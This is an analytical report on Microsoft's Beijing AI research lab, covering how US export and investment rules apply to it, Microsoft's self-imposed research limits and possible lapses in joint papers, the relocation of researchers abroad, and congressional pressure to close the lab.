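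The affiliates rule extended the Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed organisations own at least half. It applied for about six weeks in 2025 before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months. If the rule returns in January, it will not restrict what Microsoft sends to the lab, because Microsoft owns it. It could restrict what Microsoft or the lab sends to the lab's Chinese partners. For example, a wholly owned subsidiary of Megvii would face the same restrictions as Megvii even if it were not listed itself.

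The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules, which took effect on 2 January 2025, forbid Americans to make some investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI and require them to report others. A wholly owned lab is largely exempt, because an exception covers dealings between an American parent and a foreign company it controls, as long as the money supports activities outside the rules' scope or continues work the foreign company was doing before the rules took effect. Microsoft can therefore keep paying the Beijing lab's salaries. It would have more difficulty paying the lab to start training a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, a scale at which the rules prohibit investment. Congress wrote the programme into statute in December 2025 and ordered new regulations, so these details may change.

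### Four things a Redmond team might share

Suppose a safety team in Redmond wants to give colleagues at the Beijing lab (a) a published safety paper, (b) an unpublished evaluation report, (c) the weights of an unreleased model and (d) time on restricted chips. The colleagues are Chinese citizens who work full-time for Microsoft and have no ties to the military or to listed organisations.

(a) The team can send the published paper at once and discuss its contents, since the regulations do not apply to it. If a Beijing colleague asks about something that is not in the paper, such as a trick that made the method work, the answer is unpublished information, and the team has to treat it like the evaluation report.

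(b) An evaluation report describing how often the model gave dangerous answers, and how the testers got it to do so, probably needs no licence either. If the team means to publish the report and is free to, it is exempt as fundamental research. If Microsoft means to keep it private, it is most likely EAR99. Nobody needs a bare table of scores to develop, produce or use anything, so it may not count as technology or be subject to the regulations at all.

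The team would still have to read the report before sending it. If an appendix reproduces the model's correct answers about making a nerve agent, it may contain listed technology that needs a licence for China, and the simplest remedy is to remove the appendix. Microsoft would also need a licence, even for an EAR99 report, if one of the readers was on leave from a listed university. An exemption might help in that case, because unlisted technology falls outside the regulations when people release it to develop a standard that they intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security includes procedures for checking whether products conform to a standard. A team could therefore rely on the exemption if it was working with others on a public standard for testing models, but not if it was only sharing its results.

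(c) Microsoft could probably send the weights to its Beijing employees without a licence, even though they may be the most valuable file an AI company has. No entry on the Control List has named weights since 19 November, so they are most likely EAR99. There is some doubt about this because the January 2025 rule classed weights as technology, but they could equally be called software or part of the product itself, and the Bureau did not settle the question when it deleted the entry. The Bureau can also impose licence requirements on a single company by individual notice, so Microsoft may be under restrictions that outsiders do not know about. Microsoft's own limits are stricter than the law.

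The team could avoid most of these doubts by keeping the model on an American server and letting the Beijing staff use it remotely. According to Wiley, the Bureau has long held that remote use of software is not an export if the users cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Remote use would be enough for many kinds of safety testing, but not for research on a model's internal workings, which usually requires the weights.

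(d) Whether the team can offer chip time depends on where the chips are. Microsoft may be free to send a model's weights to Beijing, but it needs a licence to put the chips to run it there. If the chips are in the United States, the Beijing staff can probably log in to them without a licence. The November rule applies to chips that someone exports or moves once they are abroad, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule targets data centres in third countries.

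The hardest case is a large Microsoft data centre in a country such as Japan. The new rule does not apply below the threshold of 12 million units. Above it, the answer depends on whether the lab counts as a Chinese company, meaning one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The lab's ultimate parent is in Redmond, which suggests that the rule does not cover it. But one could argue that a Chinese subsidiary that employs the researchers has its own headquarters in Beijing, which would be enough for the rule to apply. When the Bureau introduced a separate licence requirement for chips going to Singapore and four other countries, it expressly exempted companies with American parents, but its summary of the data-centre rule mentions no such exemption. Microsoft could ask the Bureau for an advisory opinion, and would be wise to do so before giving the lab that much computing power abroad.

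## What is the Beijing lab barred from doing, and do the limits hold?

Microsoft restricts its Beijing researchers more tightly than US export law does. They may not work with people from Chinese military institutes, or with academics at universities on two US government lists. Microsoft also restricts their work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media (computer-generated pictures, sound and video). It kept them off the teams that tried GPT-4 before its release.

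Critics have searched the lab's published papers for breaches. Their examples include two likely violations of the limit on universities. They also include enough joint work on generated images and video to suggest that the limit on synthetic media is very narrow or that Microsoft does not enforce it.

### What Microsoft told the Senate

After Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified on AI before a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, he answered written questions, including one about how much Microsoft had invested in AI in China. Microsoft gave no figure, saying it tracks AI spending by business unit and not by region. Instead, it described the lab's limits and said they "go beyond" what US export controls and other laws require.

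That passage is the most precise public statement of the rules. Other limits became public through Chinese students in 2022 and through the New York Times article of January 2024.

| Limit | When it became public | Who described it | Law or company limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interns from the "Seven Sons" defence universities, and later from any university on the Entity List | Spring 2022 | Chinese students and press, in ChinAI | Company limit |
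| No joint research with anyone who studies or works at a Chinese military institute, and no internships, fellowships or grants for them | After the September 2023 hearing | Microsoft, to the Senate | Company limit |
| No partnerships with academics in China who work for a university on the Entity List or Unverified List | After the September 2023 hearing | Microsoft, to the Senate | Company limit, though the law also restricts what Microsoft may send these universities |
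| No "such collaborations in China" on sensitive uses like facial recognition or synthetic media | After the September 2023 hearing | Microsoft, to the Senate | Company limit |
| Restrictions on work related to quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media | January 2024 | Microsoft, in the article that tech4sn reproduces | Company limit, though the law now covers some quantum technology |
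| No hiring of, or work with, students and researchers from universities affiliated with China's military | January 2024 | Microsoft, in the same article | Company limit |
| No place on the small teams with early access to GPT-4 | January 2024, about events in autumn 2022 | Unnamed people, in the same article | Company limit |

The Unverified List names foreign organisations whose use of US goods the Commerce Department could not check. It is less restrictive than the Entity List, and a university can get off it by letting American officials carry out the checks.

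In the Senate answers, the limit on facial recognition and synthetic media most naturally applies only to joint work with academics in China. The sentence that sets it refers to "such collaborations" and comes straight after one about partnerships with Chinese academics. On that reading, a Beijing researcher could build a video generator alone or with colleagues in Redmond without breaking the rule.

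The statement in the New York Times article does cover the lab's own work, but it uses the word "restrictions", which could mean anything from a ban to an extra round of approval. The limit on quantum computing comes from the same article, and Smith's answers do not mention it. Part of that limit later became law, in September 2024, when the Commerce Department added quantum computers and the technology for building them to its control list.

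Microsoft also treats military institutes and listed universities differently. No one who studies or works at a military institute can intern at the lab or write papers with its staff. According to the Senate answers, the ban at listed universities covers only the academics they employ. It doesn't cover their students, although the intern rule that became public in 2022 did.

Microsoft did not define "military institute" either. The National University of Defence Technology is plainly one, since the armed forces run it. Beihang University is harder to classify because it does a great deal of defence research but answers to a civilian ministry. Microsoft also gave no start date for any of its limits, which makes it hard to judge papers from 2022 and early 2023.

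### How the limit on universities grew

The pressure began with papers the lab's researchers wrote with scholars at the National University of Defence Technology. According to the South China Morning Post, the papers' subjects included face analysis and machine reading, which is software that interprets online text. Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance raises ethics concerns for China-U.S. AI industry sharing*, from April 2019, credits the story to the Financial Times. Senator Marco Rubio said the work made Microsoft complicit in the Chinese government's human rights abuses. Helena Legarda, a researcher at a German institute that studies China, said the methods could well be contributing to the crackdown on minorities in Xinjiang (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019).

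Legarda was describing a possible use and did not trace a method from the papers to a police system. The papers were also public, so an engineer in Xinjiang could have read them no matter who wrote them. A better objection, which holds even though the papers were public, is that Microsoft's staff were helping military researchers get better at research, just as the lab did for its interns. A ban on working with military researchers addresses that objection.

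Separately, in 2019 Microsoft retired MS Celeb, a database of photographs of well-known people that researchers used to train facial recognition software. The Dispatch's early 2023 article *Microsoft, China, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* cited reports that Megvii had trained its software on a public Microsoft database, apparently MS Celeb. When a senator asked how often people in China had downloaded MS Celeb, Microsoft replied that it had no record of where the database's users were.

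The intern rule became public by accident in spring 2022, when somebody posted on a student forum at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications that the lab had stopped taking interns from certain universities. The first reports named that university and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group that includes Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology. According to later reports, the rule covered every university on the Entity List. The news became the fifth most popular topic on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, according to Jeffrey Ding, who discussed a Chinese report on the affair in ChinAI.

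Chinese readers disagreed about when the rule began. Some users of the social network Weibo dated it to the second half of 2021. Guolin Ke, a former employee of the lab, wrote that the clause had existed for years and went back to the 2019 reports, which he remembered being about the Harbin Institute of Technology. Ke was in a better position to know than the others. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft wrote the rule in 2019 and applied it loosely until 2021 or 2022.

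It was also unclear whom the rule covered. QbitAI, the Chinese outlet whose report Ding was discussing, thought the rule also excluded students from Tongji University and Xi'an Jiaotong University. This puzzled Ding, because as far as he could tell the US government had put both on the Unverified List and taken them off within months. A researcher from Xi'an Jiaotong co-wrote one of the lab's papers in late 2023, so if the lab ever excluded that university, the exclusion probably did not last long.

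The rule covered interns but not graduates applying for permanent jobs. In January 2024, Microsoft told the New York Times that it also blocks hiring from universities affiliated with the military.

The exclusion may have hurt the lab's recruiting. One Zhihu user guessed that the lab drew 30 percent of its people from the excluded universities, and another pointed out that many of these universities were in Beijing, within easy reach of the office. Neither had data. Some people discussing the news thought interns already at the lab might be able to stay if they left their university's name off joint papers. If the lab ever allowed this, anyone checking compliance by reading the affiliations on papers would have missed some of these interns.

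### The ten papers

Horizon Advisory, a US consultancy, checked the lab's papers for *Microsoft in China*, a report it wrote around the end of 2025. It reported that the lab's researchers had co-written at least ten papers on facial recognition or synthetic media since March 2024. According to the report, nine of these had co-authors from Beihang, the Harbin Institute of Technology or the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), all of which are on the Entity List. Horizon concluded that Microsoft's limits are "at best, inconsistently enforced".

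Horizon Advisory describes itself as independent and sells its analysis to businesses, investors and governments. The report's opening pages name no client who paid for it. Because the firm sells research on companies' exposure to China, it has an interest in finding such exposure, but it listed the ten papers by title, so anyone can check them.

The dates are the weakest part of Horizon Advisory's case. It dated the papers by publication or conference presentation, but researchers in this field usually post a paper online months earlier. Nine of the ten were online by December 2023, so they cannot show that the lab ignored the limits Microsoft described to the New York Times in January 2024.

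The dates matter most for USTC, which the US government put on the Entity List in May 2024. Three of the ten papers present systems for making or editing video, and the lab's researchers wrote all three with people from USTC:

- Feng, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *CCEdit*, change the style, foreground or background of an existing video while keeping its structure.
- Weng, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *ART·V*, generate a video one frame at a time, each based on the frames before it.
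- Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *MicroCinema*, first generate a still picture from a text description and then set it in motion.

All three were online by the end of November 2023, about six months before the listing, so they did not break a limit on listed universities.

The ten papers' subjects only partly fit Horizon Advisory's description. None of the papers is about recognising faces. *SpeechLM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on speech and text together to improve it at tasks such as speech recognition and translation, which is hard to call synthetic media. Eight of the other nine generate or edit images, video or 3D objects. They include *VolumeDiffusion* (2023), which turns text into 3D models, and *InstructDiffusion* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a general image-editing system. The first posted version of *InstructDiffusion* names no institution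 but the lab.

Horizon Advisory discusses the remaining paper, *PersonMAE* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), at most length. *PersonMAE* is about person re-identification, which means finding the same person in pictures from different cameras. The system cuts two overlapping regions from a photograph of a pedestrian, hides most of one, and trains a neural network to reconstruct the other from what remains visible of the first. To do this well, the network has to learn what a person looks like when a car or tree is in the way, or when the picture is badly cropped. The team trained it on about 4.2 million images from the internet. On one standard test it scored 79.8 percent, eight points higher than the previous best method.

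The network works from the whole body, including clothes and bags, so it is not facial recognition, but a police force could use it for much the same purpose, even when the camera cannot see a face. Horizon Advisory also found a 2022 article in a Chinese journal, with a co-author from the lab, that called the technique a key link in intelligent video surveillance. Microsoft told the Senate that the lab avoids collaborations on sensitive uses "like" facial recognition. Most readers would take that to include tracking people from camera to camera. *PersonMAE* appeared in November 2023, within about two months of the Senate hearing, and three of its seven authors were at USTC. USTC was not yet on the Entity List, but the paper is still hard to reconcile with Microsoft's answer.

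The same problem arises with synthetic media. The three video papers are collaborations with academics in China, since each has co-authors who listed USTC as their only affiliation. A generated video is synthetic media in the ordinary sense of the term. Microsoft has not published a definition, and it may have meant something narrower, such as fake footage of real people, in which case a tool for animating a picture would be allowed.

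The lab's managers must have thought this work was allowed. Baining Guo, now the lab's deputy head, co-authored *CCEdit*, *MicroCinema* and *InstructDiffusion*, and several of the papers have public project websites. Researchers evading a company rule would hardly have put a senior manager's name on the papers. So the limit is probably narrow, and Smith's answer probably led senators to think it was broader.

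One of the ten papers is safety research. *ORES*, which *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) dates to 2023, is about how to stop an image generator from producing forbidden content while still letting people type whatever they like. Horizon Advisory correctly counted it as a paper on synthetic media. A strict ban on synthetic media research would therefore stop the lab from working with Chinese academics on making image generators safer.

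### Two likely lapses

Two papers are harder for Microsoft to reconcile with its limit on universities. One, *HORIZON* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2022), presents a way of generating 360-degree panoramas and is unrelated to the consultancy Horizon Advisory. Three of its authors were at the lab and two were at Beihang, where one of them, Shuai Ma, is a professor. Horizon Advisory dates Beihang's listing to March 2023, but the university has been on the Entity List since 2001. It is also one of the Seven Sons.

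The team first posted the paper in October 2022, several months after the intern rule became public. If the limit on employed academics was already in force, the paper broke it. If Microsoft added that limit in 2023, the project predated it, but Yan and colleagues still published the paper at a leading AI conference in 2024 with the Beihang names on it. They had posted a revised version that January, after Microsoft told the Senate that the lab does not partner with such academics.

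The other paper, *ART* (Pu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is the only one of the ten that first appeared after January 2024. It can generate pictures in 50 or more transparent layers, so a graphic designer can move or change one element without affecting the rest. The paper was posted in February 2025 and lists four institutions: the lab, Tsinghua University, Peking University and USTC. By then USTC had been on the Entity List for nine months.

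The team built its system on FLUX.1 and Llama 3.1, which both came out in the summer of 2024, after USTC was listed. At least one person with a USTC affiliation therefore seems to have worked on a project that the lab carried out largely after the listing.

The paper does not show which of its 17 authors belong to which of the four institutions. If the person from USTC was an academic there, the lab broke the limit that Microsoft described to the Senate. If the person was a student intern, the lab kept to that limit but broke the intern rule as Chinese students understood it in 2022. A more innocent explanation is that the person had already left USTC but still used the old affiliation.

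Publishing either paper jointly would not in itself have broken US law. These are only two of the lab's many papers, and Horizon Advisory was looking for breaches, so its ten examples do not show how common breaches are. This evidence suggests that Microsoft applies the limit on universities to most of the lab's work but does not catch everything. Bylines are a poor test in any case, because they leave out projects that never led to a paper.

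### How Microsoft has replied

The part of *Microsoft in China* on the lab contains no response from Microsoft to the ten papers. Microsoft has answered similar criticism in general terms. After a 2023 article in The Dispatch mentioned the earlier papers with the National University of Defence Technology, a spokesperson said that Microsoft fully complies with US laws, including export controls and sanctions.

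Microsoft very likely does comply with the export rules, but that doesn't answer the critics' complaint that it told senators and reporters about limits stricter than the law and then did not keep to them. Microsoft could address this complaint by publishing the limits in full, with start dates and definitions. Horizon Advisory also wants a complete and verified account of Microsoft's research and partnerships in China, and argues that without one, American officials can only react to each new press report.

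Outside the lab, Microsoft seems to have become stricter. In April 2025 it cut off Sun Yat-sen University and the genomics company BGI from its office software, Microsoft 365, with little warning. Trivium China guessed in *Is Microsoft quiet-quitting China?* (2025) that Microsoft was reducing its risk of breaking US sanctions, either on its own initiative or under pressure from Washington. If so, Microsoft has probably looked more closely at the lab's partnerships too.

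### Models and chips

The limit on GPT-4 is simpler than the others, and nobody has produced evidence that Microsoft broke it. In January 2024, New York Times reporters dated the limit to "last fall", according to the text tech4sn reproduces. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the early access must have been in autumn 2022. The reporters did not say whether Microsoft or OpenAI decided on the limit. Export law did not require it, because the control list did not cover such a model at the time.

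The limit applied to a model that was still secret, and the lab's researchers could use OpenAI's products once those products were on sale. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, to describe 100 test videos and draft instructions for editing them. Weng and colleagues used pictures from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, in a paper they posted within about two months of the generator's release.

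By then Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models to Chinese companies. According to *Microsoft in China*, the Beijing software contractor Beyondsoft told investors in July 2023 that it was among the first Chinese firms with access to them through Azure. It would have been odd for Microsoft to deny its own scientists a product it sold to Beyondsoft.

Weng and colleagues trained their video model for two weeks on four of Nvidia's A100 chips, and wrote that limited computing resources had kept them from doing more. The lab could lawfully have had the chips in Beijing since before the 2022 chip controls, or used them remotely in another country. Four chips is very few for a company like Microsoft, and many university groups could have done the same work.

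In 2025 the lab's published work on images still relied on models that anyone could download. FLUX.1, which Pu and colleagues adapted to produce layers, comes from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Llama 3.1 comes from Meta. The choice of these models may have had little to do with limits on access. Researchers who want to alter a model's internal structure need its weights, which OpenAI does not release for its leading models. Researchers also often choose an open model so that others can repeat the work. These papers all come from researchers who work on images and video, and the lab's language researchers may have had more computing power.

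Two people told The New York Times that researchers in Vancouver could freely use the OpenAI systems and computing power that leading research requires. If so, a Beijing researcher who moved to Canada would have gained access that Microsoft withheld in China.

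## Who has moved out of China, and did relocation work?

Since 2023, Microsoft has moved some of the lab's researchers from Beijing to Vancouver, and in 2024 it offered jobs abroad to up to 1,000 AI and cloud engineers in China. About a third accepted. Many senior people went to Chinese universities and companies instead, so relocation kept some people at Microsoft but did not stop others from leaving.

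Only two rows of this table concern the lab. The others cover Microsoft's other staff in China.

| Date | Whose staff | What Microsoft did | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | The Beijing lab | Sought visas to move researchers to a new Vancouver site | 20 to 40, which Microsoft disputed |
| May 2024 | AI and cloud engineers | Offered transfers to the US, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand | 700 to 800, or 1,000 |
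| November 2024 and July 2025 | The lab | Opened sites in Tokyo and Singapore | No figure for transfers |
| Early 2025 | IoT and AI Insider Lab, Shanghai | Closed it | No figure |
| October 2025 | Azure | Cut jobs and offered some people a move to Australia | No figure |
| June 2026 | Azure | Cut jobs and offered some people a move to Canada | 200 to 400 |

### The "Vancouver Plan"

On 10 June 2023 the Financial Times reported that the Beijing lab had begun applying for visas to move some of its best AI researchers to Canada. Four people who knew of the plans said the move could affect 20 to 40 staff, according to a summary in JW Insights. That would be 10 to 20 percent of a lab of about 200. A person close to Microsoft said fewer would go that year. Researchers called the move the "Vancouver Plan".

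Microsoft replied that the number was wrong and that there was no such plan, but confirmed that it was setting up a Vancouver lab under Microsoft Research Asia and that some of the staff would come from China. It also disputed the motive, saying the lab was meant to work more closely with Microsoft's engineers in the city. This is plausible, because Microsoft already had 1,700 employees there in March 2021 (Hemmadi, 2023, *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver*).

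The people who described the plan gave different reasons for it. They wanted to get away from the tension between the two governments, and Microsoft wanted to stop Chinese companies from hiring its researchers to build rivals to ChatGPT. Two researchers said they had turned down offers from Chinese internet companies and were applying for Canadian visas. Hemmadi noted that a researcher in China told the Financial Times that staff had discussed the risk of harassment by officials. Another thought technical discussion might be livelier in a country other than the United States or China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Brain Drain" MS Withdraws AI Research Center in China*. Those who had applied for visas had already decided to leave, and colleagues who preferred to stay in Beijing might have described the risks differently.

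Microsoft has not published how many people moved. In August 2026, a Reuters article carried by The Standard reported that the company had considered closing the lab but decided to relocate some of its top people instead. The size of the Vancouver site is a poor guide to the number, because the site also hires people who never worked in Beijing. For example, Yuhang He, a senior researcher, joined in February 2025 after a doctorate at Oxford, according to a Microsoft staff profile.

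### What a researcher gains by moving

The New York Times reported in January 2024 that Beijing researchers who move to Vancouver gain free use of OpenAI systems and computing power. *Microsoft won't shut down the Beijing AI Lab*, a newsletter by The Abacus about the article, repeats the claim more loosely and adds no new source. The claim therefore still depends on two unnamed people, though it fits other public information about the lab.

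Reuters attributed the limits on what Microsoft's engineers in China can use to US export controls on chips and AI models. This is only partly right for chips, because staff in Beijing can probably lawfully use machines in the United States by logging in remotely. For models, Microsoft's own caution is the better explanation, because the US government never enforced its control on model weights.

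If Chinese citizens gain this access by moving to Vancouver, then Microsoft's limits depend on where someone works, not on nationality. The law on deemed reexports depends on citizenship or permanent residence, but it seldom restricts AI research.

Moving researchers out of China addresses only some of Microsoft's worries. People who knew of its internal debate told The New York Times that China might hack or infiltrate the lab, or that researchers might leave for Chinese companies close to the government. Moving people and their files to Canada makes hacking and infiltration harder, but it does little to stop a researcher in Vancouver from leaving for a Chinese company.

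It is also unclear from the two people's account whether Chinese citizens in Vancouver may work with unreleased OpenAI models. Microsoft kept Beijing staff off the early GPT-4 teams in autumn 2022, before the Vancouver site existed, so that decision doesn't show how it would treat a Chinese citizen in Canada.

A limit based on location would make third countries more promising than China for AI safety exchange visits. An American company could host a Chinese safety researcher in Vancouver or Singapore and teach them test methods that it would hesitate to send to Beijing. But a visitor from Alibaba would still return to work for a competitor.

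### The 2024 offers

Microsoft offered transfers on a much larger scale in May 2024. The offers went to engineers in machine learning and cloud computing, including people on the Azure team, and press reports did not describe these engineers as staff of the research lab. Feng and Pan reported in *Microsoft 'offers relocation for workers in China'* that employees had until 7 June to decide and could stay in their jobs if they refused. Microsoft told the state-run newspaper China Daily the same.

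Employees' choice was constrained. One of Feng and Pan's sources said that Microsoft had stopped hiring in China, so an engineer who stayed could expect few openings to move into. Employees also had less than a month to decide whether to take their families abroad. One told the Chinese news site The Paper that everyone was confused, according to KTVZ's *Microsoft asks some employees in China to move to other countries*. Quartz reported that Microsoft had told staff the transfers would strengthen its cloud and AI work worldwide.

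The Wall Street Journal reported 700 to 800 offers, most of them to engineers of Chinese nationality, according to Semafor's *Microsoft's offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing's AI ambitions*. Two years later, Reuters' sources said 1,000. Both seem to mean the same programme, since Quartz listed the destinations as the United States, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, and Reuters wrote of the United States and three other Western countries. The Journal reported in the week the offers went out, so its count may have missed later ones. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Asks Some Staff In China To Relocate* gives a total of around 7,000 engineers, apparently for Microsoft's whole research and engineering group in Asia, which would mean that between a tenth and a seventh of them got an offer.

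About a third accepted, according to Reuters' sources, or between 230 and 330 people depending on whose count of the offers is right. Microsoft confirmed the offers to Reuters but gave no numbers. A third is arguably quite a lot for a move to another continent at a few weeks' notice, especially when people could refuse and keep their jobs, though Reuters presented it as a failure to persuade them.

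The same sources said that many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do research at the highest level and stay near their families. They did not say how many. Some of the people who turned down Microsoft's offer must have kept working for the company in China. Their number is unknown, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of how much talent the company lost.

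### More sites abroad, fewer cloud jobs in China

The lab kept expanding outside mainland China, opening sites in Tokyo in 2024 and Singapore in 2025. Furu Wei, the lab's chief scientist, leads both the Singapore site and the lab's general AI group, so Singapore has a senior role in the research that would gain most from better access to models and chips. Microsoft can also offer Chinese researchers who do not want to live in Canada a place at either site, closer to home.

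Moving researchers to Hong Kong doesn't give them easier legal access to advanced chips, because US export rules have treated it as part of China since the end of 2020. Microsoft's *Senior/Principal Researcher* (2026), a September 2026 vacancy there, is for a specialist in AI agents and in models that handle images and sound. It still lists Beijing and Shanghai as the lab's major sites, and a matching advertisement, now closed, offered research posts in those two cities. Any hiring freeze Microsoft imposed on the lab in 2024 has since ended.

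Microsoft's other operations in China have been shrinking. The company opened its IoT and AI Insider Lab in 2019. Chen visited the lab on 31 March 2025 and reports in *Microsoft shutters AI lab in Shanghai, signalling a broader pullback from China* that it was dark and empty, with the logo gone.

Azure staff have had less choice with each round of transfer offers. An engineer who turned down a transfer in 2024 kept the job. In October 2025, Microsoft cut jobs on the team and offered some people a move to Australia. It cut more jobs in June 2026, and *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Hundreds of Azure Jobs in China* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the people affected had to leave on 6 July. They got severance based on length of service, plus up to seven months' pay. Some could transfer to Canada, but anyone who declined lost their job.

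These cuts probably had more to do with data than with AI expertise, since the Microsoft AI teams in Shanghai and Suzhou were unaffected. A US Justice Department programme that began in 2025 restricts which datasets American organisations may send to employees in China, and China has tightened its own data laws since 2021.

TrendForce's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Up to 400 Azure Jobs in China* (2026) cites a Chinese estimate that Microsoft has cut more than 4,000 jobs in China since 2023, nearly 30 percent of the almost 15,000 it has cut worldwide. The worldwide total is too low, because Microsoft announced 10,000 cuts in January 2023 and about 15,000 more in mid-2025, and the figure for China may also be wrong.

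### Who went to Chinese employers

Han Hu is the clearest recent example of a researcher who left the lab for a Chinese rival. He was a principal researcher in its visual computing group and joined the internet company Tencent in early 2025, according to Cheng in *Tencent's Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*. There he led work on models that interpret images, in the unit that develops Tencent's Hunyuan models. He has since reportedly resigned, and Tencent chose a former OpenAI researcher, Tian Yonglong, to succeed him. Hu's case shows that Tencent could hire senior people from the lab, but it doesn't show that relocation drove him out, because it is not public whether Microsoft ever offered him a post abroad.

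Two other departures often appear in the same stories, but neither clearly involves the lab. In May 2025, WizardLM, a Beijing-based Microsoft group that worked on language models, also left for Tencent's Hunyuan unit. Can Xu, one of its leading researchers, announced the move on X. *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* (Wiggers, 2025) describes the group as a Microsoft AI research group but does not say it was part of Microsoft Research Asia. The move still matters for Microsoft because Tencent gained a team that was used to working together.

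The other is Li Hongzhi, whose appointment at Tongji University in Shanghai was reported in May 2026. Huang, in *Lead Microsoft AI scientist Li Hongzhi joins China's Tongji University*, reported that he had spent more than ten years at Microsoft Research and then led the generative AI group at Microsoft AI Asia. Neither job appears to have been at the lab, since Tongji University's *Hongzhi Li* places his earlier research and engineering posts at Microsoft's US headquarters, and Microsoft AI is a product division. The same profile names him as an expert under a national scheme for recruiting senior talent from overseas. Chinese institutions therefore recruit Microsoft staff abroad too, and can still recruit a researcher who has been moved to Vancouver.

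It is not clear that Lidong Zhou, the lab's managing director, has left. Microsoft Research Asia's About page now shows Samir Mittal, a vice president of research and development, under "Leadership", but Zhou's Microsoft profile still gives his title as managing director.

### Did the policy keep talent from Chinese rivals?

Some evidence suggests that relocation worked. The two researchers who refused Chinese offers in 2023 and applied for Canadian visas saw Vancouver as an alternative to a Chinese employer. Alain Crozier, who ran Microsoft's China business until 2021, told Reuters that the company had cut its attrition rate there from about 17 percent in the mid-2010s to under 10 percent, partly by offering staff opportunities abroad. People who move may also stay away for a long time. Most of the Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang tracked in the United States stayed there, though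 they had chosen America without a push from an employer.

The opposite interpretation is that Microsoft made its best people choose between their country and their employer, and many chose their country. The account from Reuters' sources fits this, and the hiring freeze would have made staying at Microsoft in China look like a poor career choice. But in 2024 engineers could refuse a transfer and keep their jobs, so the offer alone did not force anybody out. The limits on which tools people could use in China probably did more damage. A researcher at Microsoft could not have the best tools and also stay in Beijing near ageing parents, and Tencent could come closer to offering both.

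On present evidence, relocation probably helped Microsoft keep the few hundred people who accepted, but the restrictions that made moving attractive also helped Chinese employers recruit the others. Whether Microsoft lost fewer people overall depends on how many of those who refused then left.

A rough calculation gives the number of departures at which the offers would have stopped reducing Microsoft's losses. Suppose 1,000 people got offers, 333 moved, and all of those who moved stayed with Microsoft for two years. If 10 percent of the group would have left each year without the offers, Microsoft would have lost 190 people over the two years. The offers therefore reduced its losses if fewer than 190 of the 667 who refused, or about 28 percent, left in that time. At the older attrition rate of 17 percent a year, the break-even point rises to 311 people, or 47 percent. Both rates cover Microsoft's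 whole workforce in China and departures to any employer, and Chinese companies presumably try harder to hire top AI engineers than average ones.

Microsoft could show whether relocation worked by publishing where the people who got relocation offers were working two years later, alongside the same figures for similar engineers who got none. The comparison matters because Chinese companies were hiring AI engineers eagerly then and would have hired some of them anyway. It would also help to know how many of those who moved returned to China later to work for another employer.

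Outsiders could do much of this without Microsoft's help. They could list everyone who gave the Beijing lab as their affiliation on a 2022 paper, then look up where each person works now, much as Sheehan and Zhuang did for their 100 researchers. Counting how many people moved to Vancouver and how many joined Chinese employers each year would show whether departures to Chinese rivals rose after the 2023 transfers began. The same count for another foreign company's researchers in China would help separate the effect of Microsoft's policy from that of the hiring boom.

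## Why has Washington pressed the lab but not closed it?

Moving researchers to Vancouver was a compromise. Some American politicians want Microsoft to close the Beijing lab, and Microsoft has considered doing so. The lab is still open mainly because no US law forbids what it does, and because Congress has been more interested in other parts of Microsoft's business with China. Microsoft's importance to the US government has probably helped too.

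### The case against the lab

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has been the lab's bluntest critic. In September 2023 he asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, whether the company was "too entwined" with China, according to The News International's *US legislators stress as Microsoft forms smooth AI ties with 'rival' China*. But Smith began his testimony that day by praising the plan to regulate AI that Hawley had written with a Democratic colleague, according to Miller (2023) in *Transcript*.

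Smith visited Beijing that December and met the Chinese commerce minister. The New York Post asked members of Congress what they thought, and the blog Awesome Capital reproduces its article as *Microsoft's cozy AI ties with China* (2023). Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the House committee on China, told the Post that the Communist Party would use AI for "evil techno-totalitarian purposes" and warned of the risks of doing AI research with it. Hawley wanted Congress to block such partnerships. In January 2024, the day after the New York Times article on the lab appeared, he posted his advice to Microsoft: "Shut it down." International Business Times UK reproduces the post in *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*.

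These statements reflect three more specific worries: that China could spy on Microsoft through the lab, that the lab's researchers leave for companies tied to the Chinese state, and that its work helps the police watch people.

People who knew of Microsoft's internal debate described the danger of spying to The New York Times as hypothetical. No public case of espionage through the lab seems to have emerged since, though a secret investigation is possible.

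The House Committee on Homeland Security questioned Smith about Chinese hacking on 13 June 2024 and published the official record as *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025). Hackers backed by the Chinese government had used a stolen Microsoft key in 2023 to read US officials' email. Mark Green, the Republican chairman, called Microsoft's presence in China one of his biggest concerns and named the lab as part of that presence. Nobody mentioned the lab again during the hearing, which lasted nearly three hours.

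Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, read out an AI system's description of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services, and asked whether Microsoft complied. Smith said that it did not, and that China does not apply every law it enacts. He said that he refused requests himself, and that Microsoft gave its staff in China no authority to grant them. Gimenez replied that China arrests people instead of suing them, and that he did not trust Smith's answer.

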